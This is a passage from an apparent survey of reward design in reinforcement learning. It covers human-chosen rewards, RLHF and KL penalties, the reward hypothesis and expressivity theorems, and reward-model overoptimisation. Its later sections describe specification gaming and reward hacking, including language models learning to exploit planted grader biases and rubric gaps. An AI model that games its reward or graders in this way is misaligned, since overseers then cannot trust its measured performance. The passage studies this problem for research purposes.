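Booth and colleagues then gave the same task to 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings, and those with the best agents would earn a bonus. The true score would have worked as a reward, but 97% of the participants shaped it. Fifty-three percent submitted a reward function whose best policy failed the task in at least one arrangement of the food and water.

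The interviews suggest why. One participant reasoned that it was best to be neither hungry nor thirsty and worst to be both, and chose these rewards:

- 1 for neither
- 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty
- −0.35 for thirsty but not hungry
- −1 for both

The algorithm adds rewards up, so an agent that stands at the water and keeps drinking collects 0.3 at every step. Going for food means risking thirst and a walk back at −1 per step, so the best policy is to drink forever, even though the rewards look sensible as a ranking of situations. Most participants (83%) rated situations in this way, and only 30% mentioned how rewards would accumulate. They were experts with only four numbers to set, and they made the same mistake that was behind the spilling robot.

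Booth and colleagues also found that 15 of the 22 participants who could be assessed had overfitted their reward, meaning that they passed over another reward that worked much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. This test is fairly loose, since one such case was enough to count, and the whole experiment used one small world. The finding about invalid rewards is stronger because it does not depend on the algorithm. Some of those rewards worked when food and water were close together but failed when they were far apart. This supports the idea in *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) that a machine should treat a written reward as evidence of what its designer wants.

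### Rewarding a language model

Nobody can define a helpful answer to an arbitrary question with four numbers, or even four hundred. For cases like this, Christiano's note on Arbital proposes training a model to predict human judgements and using its predictions in their place. This became the standard way of turning a language model into a chatbot.

People first compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A reward model then learns to give each answer a score, *r*, that accounts for these choices. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula:

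*P*(people choose A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)).

If both answers have the same score, the probability that a person chooses A is 50%. If A scores 1 point more, it is 73%, and with a lead of 3 points it is 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as likely as possible. Only the difference between the scores matters, so a score of 2 has no meaning without another answer to compare it with. The formula also can't distinguish a choice that everyone found difficult from one that two groups with opposite values each found easy. If 73% of people choose A, the lead is 1 point in both cases.

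In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI asked people to rank four to nine answers to each prompt, so each ranking produced 6 to 36 pairs. They trained a reward model on these pairs, then trained a language model using its scores as the reward. People preferred the language model's answers to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large.

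A reward model is reliable only for answers similar to the ones people compared, and training against it for too long makes the answers worse. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty when the language model drifts from its starting point. For a prompt *x* and an answer *y*, the reward becomes

*r*(*x*, *y*) − β ln[π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*)],

where π is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer and π₀ is the probability that the starting model gave it. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. With this reward, the best policy has an exact form: it multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(*r*/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose there are only two possible answers, equally likely at the start, with scores of 2 and 1. With β = 0.5, the better answer should end up with a probability of 88%. With β = 0.1, it should have more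 than 99.99%. The mathematics therefore tells designers what a given β will do at best, but not which β to choose, since that depends on how far they can trust the reward model.

For some tasks a program can check the answer, so no model of human judgement is needed. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used this method in its R1 paper (2025). An answer to a mathematics problem earned reward if it matched the known one, and a program earned reward if it passed a set of tests. The model also earned reward for putting its reasoning and answer in the right format. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models in this part of the training because it had found that a language model could exploit them. Automatic checks are harder to fool, but flawed work can still pass them. A solution with two errors that cancel out earns full reward for its correct final number, and a sorting program tested on three lists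 can pass by storing the three answers.

For questions without a checkable answer, developers can write down what a good answer contains and have another language model grade the answers. In Anthropic's early version, *Constitutional AI* (2022), a model read two answers and a written principle and chose the answer that fitted the principle better. These choices replaced some of the human choices used to train a reward model. A rubric is more detailed than a principle. For a question about chest pain, it might award 5 points for advising an emergency call and 3 for asking about current medicines, and subtract 4 for a confident diagnosis. An answer that only advises the call and makes the diagnosis would get 1 point out of 8.

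A rubric states the designer's standards in words people can read, unlike a reward model trained on thousands of choices. But somebody still has to decide that failing to ask about medicines counts for 3 points and a hasty diagnosis for 4. Choosing these weights poses the same problem as choosing the penalty for a crash in the driving papers. The grader can also misread an answer. Developers can also combine methods. In a later stage of training R1, DeepSeek used automatic checks for reasoning and reward models for general helpfulness and harmlessness.

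### Automating the craft

Two projects from 2026 try to make reward design more systematic. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, start from a description of the task and derive a reward of the form

*R*(*x*) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w_n x_n*,

where each *x* is a measurable outcome of a whole run and each *w* is its weight.

The designer first asks why each stated objective matters. For example, avoiding traffic saves time, and avoiding tolls saves money. The answers are the fundamental objectives, and the designer then chooses a measure for each, such as the trip's duration in seconds or its cost in dollars.

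This usually produces too many variables, so the next step removes the redundant ones. The designer draws a diagram of which variables cause which, and an algorithm finds the easiest set to measure that covers everything of interest. A variable is covered if it is in the set or if all of its direct causes are covered. For example, if harsh braking were the only cause of both brake wear and passenger discomfort, measuring harsh braking would cover both. This can conflict with Knox's earlier advice to reward outcomes and not ways of achieving them, because the algorithm may replace an outcome with its causes whenever they are easier to measure. A reward for gentle braking, for instance, would discourage an emergency stop.

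The last step sets the weights by asking someone to compare invented trips. If a passenger would give up one point of comfort to save ten minutes, then a point of comfort is worth at most ten minutes. If they would not give it up to save five, it is worth at least five. The next question would use seven and a half minutes. With more variables the geometry is harder, but each answer still rules out part of the remaining range of weights. Shi and Knox show that the number of questions grows roughly in proportion to *n* log(*nR*/ε), where *R* is the size of the starting range and ε is the error the designer will accept.

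Each question divides the range of weights that earlier answers left possible, so the answers can never contradict one another. Shi and Knox present this as an advantage, but it also lets a careless answer rule out the right weights without anyone noticing. They report no experiments, so it is not yet known whether people can answer such questions well or whether systems trained on the resulting rewards behave better.

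Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, automate trial and error instead. They define the reward design problem as finding a reward function *R** that satisfies

*R** ∈ arg max_*R* *S*(*L*(*E*, *R*), *I*).

- *I* is the instruction, such as "push the package to the target with both hands".
- *E* is the simulated environment, and *R* is a candidate reward function.
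- *L* is the learning algorithm, so *L*(*E*, *R*) is the policy that comes out of training.
- *S* is a score for how well that policy's behaviour follows the instruction.

In their system, the language model GPT-5 divides the instruction into subtasks and writes several reward functions as code. A simulated robot trains on each one. GPT-5 then examines videos of the results, scores each subtask, describes what went wrong and revises the best reward function. The cycle runs five times. An older system, Eureka, works similarly but uses statistics about the rewards instead of videos.

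Lee and colleagues compared the two systems against human-written rewards on 12 tasks for a robot at a table and 4 for a simulated humanoid. They measured success, meaning whether the robot reached the goal, and alignment, a rating from 0 to 1 of how well it followed the instruction on the way.

| Rewards from | Table tasks: alignment | Table tasks: success | Humanoid tasks: alignment | Humanoid tasks: success |
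|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Design Agent | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | slightly above 0.42 |
| People | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

The package task shows why the two measures differ. Eureka's reward led the humanoid to throw the package to the target. The Reward Design Agent's early reward also reached full success, but with an alignment of only 0.30, because the humanoid leaned on the package with its torso. The system found weak hand contact in the videos and changed the code so that moving the package earned reward only while both hands touched it. The final alignment was 0.68.

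Automated design clearly beats the human-written rewards that came with these benchmarks. The lead over Eureka in alignment is harder to interpret, because another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, rated alignment from videos. The Reward Design Agent had spent five rounds improving its rewards using a model's feedback on such videos, so it was likely to do well with a similar judge. The definition also takes *S* as given, so someone must still specify what good behaviour is, and the search can exploit any flaw in that score.

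The search also takes many training runs. Each task has five rounds, so it needs 20 runs with four candidates per round, or 40 with eight. On the two tasks where Lee and colleagues varied the number of candidates, cutting it from eight to one reduced the success rate from 1.0 to 0.20. They suggest that a future system might find faults in a reward before training on it, which would require estimating *L*(*E*, *R*) without running *L*.

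No method in use can predict in general what behaviour a reward will produce. Designers can sometimes calculate the best policy for a reward in advance, as Booth and colleagues did for their small grid and as the formula with β allows for a language model. But training may settle on a different policy, and the results from Hungry Thirsty suggest the outcome depends heavily on the algorithm and its settings. For a household robot or a chatbot, designers have to train the system to find out what their reward will produce, and then they see its behaviour only in the situations they thought to test.

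## Can every goal be written as a reward?

In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number, the reward, which an agent receives repeatedly. If this is true, every goal has a reward that captures it, and a theory of reward has to explain how to find that reward. If some goal has no such reward, any reward a designer tries is only a proxy for it, and the theory needs something besides reward.

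*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives another reason the question matters. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. By that definition, if every goal amounts to maximising reward, solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI.

Whether the hypothesis is true depends on what counts as a goal. If a goal is one desired policy, with a single correct action in each state, the hypothesis is true. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) note in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* that this is easy to prove, since a reward of 1 for the correct action and −1 for any other is enough. But a designer who could write this reward would already know what to do in every state. The reward also treats all mistakes alike, so a robot gets the same penalty for parking in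 the wrong corner as for driving down the stairs. Skalse and Abate (2024) argue in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that training on a hard task rarely finds the best policy, so a reward also has to rank the imperfect ones correctly. Most of the theorems therefore treat a goal as a ranking.

### From preferences to numbers

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out when a utility function can represent someone's preferences between gambles. They required four conditions, or axioms:

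- **Completeness:** for any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- **Independence:** someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to a coin flip between a banana and chocolate.
- **Continuity:** if someone prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

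Continuity makes it possible to assign numbers to outcomes. In the self-driving car example, a successful trip was worth 10 and staying parked 0. If the owner is indifferent between staying parked and driving with a crash risk of 1 in 1,000, the value *x* of a crash must satisfy 0.999 × 10 + 0.001*x* = 0, so *x* is −9,990. Independence ensures that the same value works in every other gamble. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when some utility function always gives the preferred gamble the higher expected utility.

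This gives a number to each complete run, whereas reinforcement learning needs one for each step. Bowling and colleagues point out that the reward for a step can simply be the change in utility it causes:

*r* = *u*(history including the new step) − *u*(history before it).

These rewards add up to the utility of the run, so the four axioms are enough if a reward may depend on everything that has happened. But computing such a reward could require a complete memory of the past.

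### A condition on time

To get a Markov reward, which depends only on the present step, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Roughly, putting the same step in front of two possible futures may shrink the difference between them but may not reverse it. If *t* is a step, *A* and *B* are futures, and *tA* is the step followed by *A*, then

*u*(*tA*) − *u*(*tB*) = γ(*t*)[*u*(*A*) − *u*(*B*)],

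where γ(*t*) lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the step. The axiom itself uses only preferences between gambles. When γ(*t*) is 1, for example, someone facing a coin flip between two futures does not care which of them has the extra step in front of it.

Now let *B* be an empty future with a utility of 0, so that *tB* is just the step itself. If *r*(*t*) is the utility of that step, the equation becomes

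*u*(*tA*) = *r*(*t*) + γ(*t*)*u*(*A*).

This is the usual formula for a return, written one step at a time. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy the five axioms if and only if a Markov reward and a discount of this kind represent them. The group has also published a version of the theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

The theorem makes a vague hypothesis testable. The instruction "never clean the same room twice in a row" fails the test if the state doesn't record the last room cleaned. Suppose the kitchen is dirtier than the hall, so cleaning it is normally worth more. If the robot has just cleaned the kitchen, its owner prefers that it clean the hall next. The first step has reversed the owner's ranking of the two futures, which no γ(*t*) between 0 and 1 can do.

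For preferences that pass, Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm that finds the reward and discount by asking for break-even gambles. If a step is worth 4 and the same step taken twice is worth 7, its discount is 7/4 − 1 = 0.75. The discount can differ from step to step. Most reinforcement learning uses a single discount, so it can express fewer goals.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh reached a similar result in the same year by adding successively stronger conditions to the four axioms.

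| Added condition | What represents the preferences |
|---|---|
| None | A separate number for each complete run |
| Memorylessness: the past never changes which future is better | A reward for each step, and a positive multiplier on everything after it |
| Additivity: the past never changes how much better a future is | A plain sum of rewards |
| Path-obliviousness: only the first and last states matter | The potential of the last state minus that of the first |

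Memorylessness is nearly the same as the fifth axiom, and Bowling and colleagues prove the two equivalent if γ(*t*) may also exceed 1. The difference between the second and third rows matters in practice because a designer who supplies only rewards may misrepresent preferences that are rational and memoryless but need two numbers per step. Path-obliviousness suits chess, where only the result counts, but not gymnastics, where judges score the whole performance. The formula for path-obliviousness is Ng and colleagues' reward-shaping formula without the discount.

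### Tasks that no Markov reward captures

A year earlier, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, had started from behaviour. In their set-up a designer, Alice, has a task in mind and can convey it to a learner, Bob, only through a Markov reward. Alice can define the task in three ways:

- **A set of acceptable policies.** These must all tie for the highest return, with every other policy below them.
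- **An ordering of policies.** Alice might call some great, some good and some bad, and their returns must follow that order.
- **An ordering of trajectories**, which are records of states and actions. Alice might prefer runs that reach the goal safely in under 30 steps, or at least reach a halfway point in under 20.

Abel and colleagues proved that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward captures. Their simplest interesting example has two states and requires the agent to take a different action in each. Markov rewards also can't capture the opposite task, which requires the same action in both states.

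For example, a delivery robot alternates between two corridors regardless of its actions, and it can keep left or right in each one. Either side is acceptable as long as the robot uses the same one in both corridors, so the only acceptable policies are left–left and right–right.

Suppose some reward makes both acceptable policies optimal. The robot's choice of side never affects where it goes next, so changing sides in one corridor changes only the reward earned there. Left–left is optimal, so left must earn at least as much as right in the first corridor. Right–right is also optimal, so right must earn at least as much as left there. The two sides therefore earn the same in the first corridor and, by the same argument, in the second. All four policies then have the same return, so the unacceptable ones are optimal too.

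It doesn't help to let the acceptable policies have different returns, as long as both beat the unacceptable ones. If *J* is a policy's return, then

*J*(left–left) + *J*(right–right) = *J*(left–right) + *J*(right–left),

because both totals count each side of each corridor once, with the same weights. If both acceptable policies beat both mixed ones, the total on the left would have to be larger.

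Alice could settle for rewarding left in both corridors. This makes an acceptable policy optimal, but it gives the lowest score to a robot that always keeps right, which is also acceptable. A chatbot developer could have the same problem. Suppose the model may use British or American spelling, as long as it uses the same one with every user. No reward that scores each conversation separately can express this rule, because two users' prompts correspond to the two corridors.

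To see how common such tasks are, Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, usually with four states and three actions. They found inexpressible tasks under nearly all the conditions they tried, and found more when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. Real tasks are not random, so these results don't show how often designers will encounter inexpressible ones.

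Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. But it needs the task as an explicit list, and with three actions, four states allow 3⁴ = 81 policies and 20 states allow about 3.5 billion. Knowing that a reward exists is therefore much easier than finding it for a realistic task.

Another of their theorems is more troubling for a general theory. A task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both. The designers of a household robot might therefore need to know which house it will work in before they can choose a reward.

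### Adding memory

A natural reply is that these examples leave relevant history out of the state. If the state includes the side the robot last kept to, designers can give a reward of 1 for keeping to the same side and 0 for changing. Both acceptable policies then collect the full reward, and the mixed ones collect nothing. Similarly, in the cleaning example, the owner's preferences no longer reverse once the state records the last room.

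Memory also helps with some attitudes to risk. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, chance first gives the agent 0 or 1, and the agent then chooses 0 or 1 to add to it. Suppose the designer scores a strategy by its average total minus 3 times the variance of the total. Always choosing 1 gives totals of 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, so it scores 0.75. Choosing the opposite of whatever chance gave makes the total exactly 1 every time, which scores 1. The agent has to remember the first number to do this, and a reward can teach it to if its state includes the running total. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) cites work from 2025 that uses a similar method for goals such as keeping a total within a given range.

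The extra memory makes learning harder. If a robot has to clean each of ten rooms once a week, recording which ones it has cleaned turns every state into 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. Recording the full history adds far more, since a run of 20 steps with ten possibilities at each has 10²⁰ possible histories. For this reason, Abel, Dabney and colleagues doubt that rewards based on full histories are a reasonable target for learning. Designers also have to know which facts to record.

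A language model's state already includes the whole conversation so far, so a reward can easily depend on earlier remarks. It still can't express the spelling rule, which depends on other conversations. Designers could add those to the state too, but if they can enlarge the state whenever a goal doesn't fit, the reward hypothesis becomes almost impossible to refute, and we learn little from it about machines with limited memory.

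### More than one number

Other goals can't be written as a reward because they break one of the original four axioms, and memory doesn't help. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, consider an outcome so bad that even the smallest chance of it is worse than any safe outcome. This preference breaks the continuity axiom. In the car example, a crash value of −9,990 makes a risk of 1 in 1,000 acceptable, and −99,990 makes 1 in 10,000 acceptable, but no finite penalty brings the acceptable risk down to zero.

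Shakerinava and colleagues show that such preferences need two numbers, which the machine compares in order. It first maximises the probability of staying safe and considers the expected reward only to break ties. The best policies keep many of the convenient properties they have with ordinary rewards. If Alice had only a finite list of policies to rank, a large enough single penalty would produce the same ranking. No single penalty is large enough when policies can act at random, because two policies can then differ in risk by an arbitrarily small amount. The strict rule also has the unwelcome result that the car never leaves the garage if driving is even slightly riskier than staying there.

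Skalse and Abate prove a more general limit. Suppose designers have several rewards, such as one for speed and one for safety, and a rule for ranking policies by their returns on each. A single Markov reward can reproduce the ranking only if a weighted sum of the separate rewards does. This excludes most other rules, such as maximising the lowest return. Skalse and Abate also show that Markov rewards typically can't express instructions like "always be able to return to the start", which concern what the machine could do as well as what it does.

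Using several rewards directly can help. Miura's *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any set of deterministic policies, there is a collection of rewards, each with a minimum return, such that exactly the policies in that set meet every minimum. In the corridor example, two rewards are enough: one gives a point for right in the first corridor and for left in the second, and the other gives points for the opposite choices. If both corridors count equally, an acceptable policy must score at least 1 on each reward.

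| Policy | First reward | Second reward | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left–left | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Right–right | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Left–right | 0 | 2 | No |
| Right–left | 2 | 0 | No |

The restriction to deterministic policies is needed because a robot that tosses a coin in each corridor would also pass. It averages 1 on both rewards, although it changes sides half the time.

### Other ways to state a goal

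*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of stating a goal. For each of the 289 ordered pairs, it proves whether the first can express every ranking of policies that the second can. Five of the 17 can each express something that the other four cannot.

| Method | What it adds | One limitation |
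|---|---|---|
| Average reward per step over an endless run | Depends only on long-run results | Ignores differences that appear only early on |
| Temporal logic, with statements such as "eventually reach the dock" | Can require something always or eventually to happen | Each run only passes or fails |
| Reward machine, which switches between reward functions as events occur | Remembers a limited number of facts | Its score can't jump after a tiny change in policy |
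| Regularised reward, which also scores how the policy spreads its choices | Can favour or penalise randomness | Has no record of earlier steps |
| A function applied to the expected return | Can ask for at least a 50% chance of success, with no credit for more | Depends on nothing except that one expected return |

Suppose a robot has a one-in-a-million chance of moving to its dock at each step and otherwise stays put. It will eventually get there with probability 1, but if the chance falls to zero, it never will. This tiny change in policy takes the goal "eventually reach the dock" from certain to impossible, but it hardly changes an ordinary discounted return, because a reward so far in the future adds almost nothing to the return.

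The most expressive methods can state nearly any goal, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that no algorithm can optimise them in general. Some need a separate reward for every combination of state, action and next state. With 100 states and four actions, that is 40,000 rewards. Subramani and colleagues did not measure how hard each method is to optimise, so designers can use their results to see what a method can express, but not to choose between methods.

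They also raise an objection to seeking more expressive methods. If only finitely many runs are possible, any ranking of gambles over them that doesn't come from assigning a utility to each run must break continuity or independence. More expressive methods are then useful only if a reasonable goal can break one of these axioms.

### Should goals obey the axioms?

Researchers disagree about how much these limits matter. In 2021 David Silver, Sutton and two colleagues argued that maximising a single reward is enough to produce intelligence and the abilities associated with it. Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in 2022 that a reward given as a single number is not enough to develop and align general AI. Both could be partly right, since a reward might produce great ability without expressing everything its designers care about.

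*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) questions two of the axioms. One of them, independence, conflicts with the choices many people make in the Allais paradox. They prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing, but they also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both options, so independence requires anyone who prefers the certain $1 million to prefer the 11% chance of $1 million too. Bowling and colleagues reply to this kind of evidence that people's behavior is separate from their goals. Someone who makes the Allais choices might decide on reflection that they were a mistake, although some people stand by them.

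The objection to completeness is harder to answer. *Three Dogmas* draws on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who argues that some values have no common measure. A stick can be longer or heavier than a billiard ball, but not simply greater. Happiness and justice may also lack a common measure, as may a walk on the beach and a breakfast.

Being unable to rank two options is different from being indifferent between them. Suppose someone can't rank the walk against the breakfast, and then the breakfast comes with better coffee. They prefer the improved breakfast to the original but still can't rank it against the walk. Assigning a single number to each option can't represent these preferences. If the walk and the original breakfast are both worth 5, the improved breakfast must be worth more than 5, and therefore more than the walk.

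When a machine planning someone's morning has to choose between two options, it could ask the person or pick either one without treating it as better, though one could argue that its choice amounts to a ranking. The designer of a reward function, however, has to give both options a number, even if nobody had a preference between them.

*Three Dogmas* asks researchers to know what they lose by using reward and to consider other ways of describing goals, but it doesn't recommend giving up reward. Abel and Ho develop this idea by comparing a reward to the wording of a sentence and the preferences it represents to the meaning. Different rewards can have the same meaning, as when potential-based shaping leaves the best policies unchanged. Their table of alternatives lists average reward and temporal logic as more expressive than Markov reward. That ordering is too simple, because for each of the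 two, Subramani and colleagues found rankings that it cannot express but Markov reward can. Abel and Ho leave open which axioms goals should obey. They suggest that researchers adopted the usual way of adding up rewards largely because it makes returns easy to compute.

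## When does a wrong reward become dangerous to optimise?

Designers usually have to optimise a reward that is wrong in some way, because no reward of the allowed kind expresses their goal or because they haven't found the one that does. The result is often useless but harmless. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind, 2020) collects about 60 examples. In one, a robot arm meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one earned reward for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the red block over instead. In another, a boat in a racing game went round in circles hitting the same bonus targets instead of finishing the race.

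Krakovna and colleagues also pointed out that a strong learning algorithm may find a flaw that a weaker one misses, so a reward that works today may fail with a better algorithm.

### Hackable pairs of rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. A proxy reward and a true reward form a hackable pair if some change of policy raises the return on the proxy and lowers the true return. If *J* is a policy's expected return, this means that there are two policies, π and π′, with

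*J*_proxy(π′) > *J*_proxy(π) and *J*_true(π′) < *J*_true(π).

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen.

| True value of attic, bedroom, kitchen | Proxy reward | Hackable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | Ignoring one room creates ties but no reversals |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | The attic alone beats the other two rooms on the proxy |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | Any two rooms really are worth more than any one |
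| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | Attic and bedroom beat the kitchen on the proxy, but are worth only 2.5 |

The table assumes that the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If it can also act at random, the answer in the first row changes. One robot might always clean only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times in ten. The first gets 1 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. The second gets 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 on the true reward, so the pair is hackable.

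Skalse and colleagues proved that this holds generally. Over all stochastic policies, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if the two rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. The proof relies on a policy's return being a sum of how often it takes each action in each state, weighted by the rewards. If two rewards rank policies differently, their returns therefore increase in different directions. Starting from any policy that sometimes takes every action, some small adjustment raises one return and lowers the other. The result still holds among policies that score nearly as high as possible on the proxy, because small adjustments are possible there too.

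If the set of policies is finite, small adjustments to a policy may not be available. Skalse and colleagues proved that there is then always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. They start with the true reward and gradually change it until it reverses the ranking of two policies. Before the ranking reverses, the two policies tie, and the reward that produces the tie is a safe proxy. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds to this theorem the condition that the policies must differ in more than one direction. If they differ only in how often the robot cleans the kitchen, a reward can only favour more cleaning, favour less or treat all the policies alike.

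This result is hard to use because designers can't check whether a proxy is unhackable without knowing the true ranking. Language models also generate text with some randomness, so the stricter theorem applies to them.

But Skalse and colleagues stress that hackable rewards do not always lead to hacking. Their definition counts even tiny losses of true reward and policies that training would never find. For example, a dishwashing robot could in principle neglect the dishes and solve climate change, which would make its reward hackable but is nothing to worry about. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automatic graders, describes an experiment in which researchers planted eight biases in a grader. Language models learned to exploit six of them, after 68 to 478 training steps, but never the other two.

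Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan's *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a less strict definition, based on a reference policy under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it, the proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it has a lower true return than the reference policy. If the robot currently cleans each of three equally valuable rooms half the time, its true return is 1.5. Maximising the proxy 1, 1, 0 guarantees at least 2, so that proxy is safe by this definition. With the proxy 1, 0, 0, the robot might clean only the attic and get 1, less than the original 1.5. This definition is closer to what designers care about, because it tests whether optimisation leaves them worse off than before.

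### How far a reward model can be trusted

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) of OpenAI measured how much optimisation a learned proxy can withstand. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of people. They treated the scores of this "gold" model as the true reward and used its choices between answers to train smaller proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-*n* sampling, which generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

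They measured optimisation by the KL divergence, which is the average of the logarithm in the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. For best-of-*n* it equals ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or about 5.9 for 1,000 answers. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score, *R*, followed these curves:

- Best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)
- Reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β ln *d*)

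Here α reflects how quickly the true score rises at first, and β how strongly over-optimisation pulls it down. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = α/2β = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers per prompt. The proxy score keeps rising after that, but the gain in the true score falls back to zero at *d* = 5, which would take about 200 billion answers per prompt.

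Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger proxies reached higher peak gold scores, while proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The drift penalty worked like stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence.

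Ordinary noise in the proxy cannot explain why the curves turn down. Suppose the proxy is the true reward plus independent noise, and the reward and the noise follow bell curves with the same variance. Each extra point on the proxy then brings half a point of true reward on average, so optimising the proxy still helps. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises results showing that the danger depends on how common extreme errors are. If they are rarer than extremely good outcomes, optimisation remains useful. As they become more common, more of the highest proxy scores come from errors, and further optimisation becomes first useless and then harmful.

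*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under fairly general conditions, the true reward changes direction at most once as optimisation gets stronger. A designer who finds a peak therefore doesn't have to look for a second one, but finding the peak requires some measure of the true reward.

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of more training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

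√min(ln *M*, *K*),

where *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and *K* is the KL divergence that designers allow. They proved bounds of this form in a simplified model and tested the part about data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. As they increased *M* from 600 to 300,000, the peak score for their smallest proxy followed the formula closely (*R*² = 0.992), although a plain logarithm fitted almost as well (0.990). If the gain is proportional to √(ln *M*), using 500 times as much data increases it by only about 40%. The formula also gives a rule for when to stop, because *K* should grow only as fast as ln *M*.

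Training on rubrics produces the same rise and fall. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, using GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both scored the model's answers to a separate set of questions. The stronger grader's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, while GPT-4o-mini's score climbed to 72%. In a similar experiment on science questions, the stronger grader's score fell by about 22 points.

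Better graders solve only part of this problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes mistakes by the grader from gaps in the rubric. *Checking the Checkers* reports that, with a weak medical grader, the share of newly credited criteria that were credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65% during training. There was no such trend with a strong grader, but other models judging the answers without a rubric still preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts.

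### When a wrong reward leads to catastrophe

The worst result in these experiments is a bad answer, but in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask when optimising a wrong reward would lead to disaster. They study rewards that depend only on the outcome, meaning the full record of what happens, and not on how the agent brought it about. The designer fixes a proxy reward in advance. A very capable agent then learns how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

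Their definition of catastrophe uses two baselines:

- **Contemporary value** is the best expected true reward from a policy chosen with no information about the environment or the designer's preferences. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, which is useless but leaves the world as it was.
- **Primordial value** is the best expected true reward from a very capable agent whose reward contains no information about what the designer wants. A superintelligent robot might rearrange the world to produce camera images that an untrained network happens to score highly.

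Marklund and colleagues consider cases where the contemporary value is well above zero and the primordial value is close to zero. They set a safety threshold between the two and call performance below it catastrophic. By this definition, the danger comes from competence, because an incompetent agent leaves things roughly as they are.

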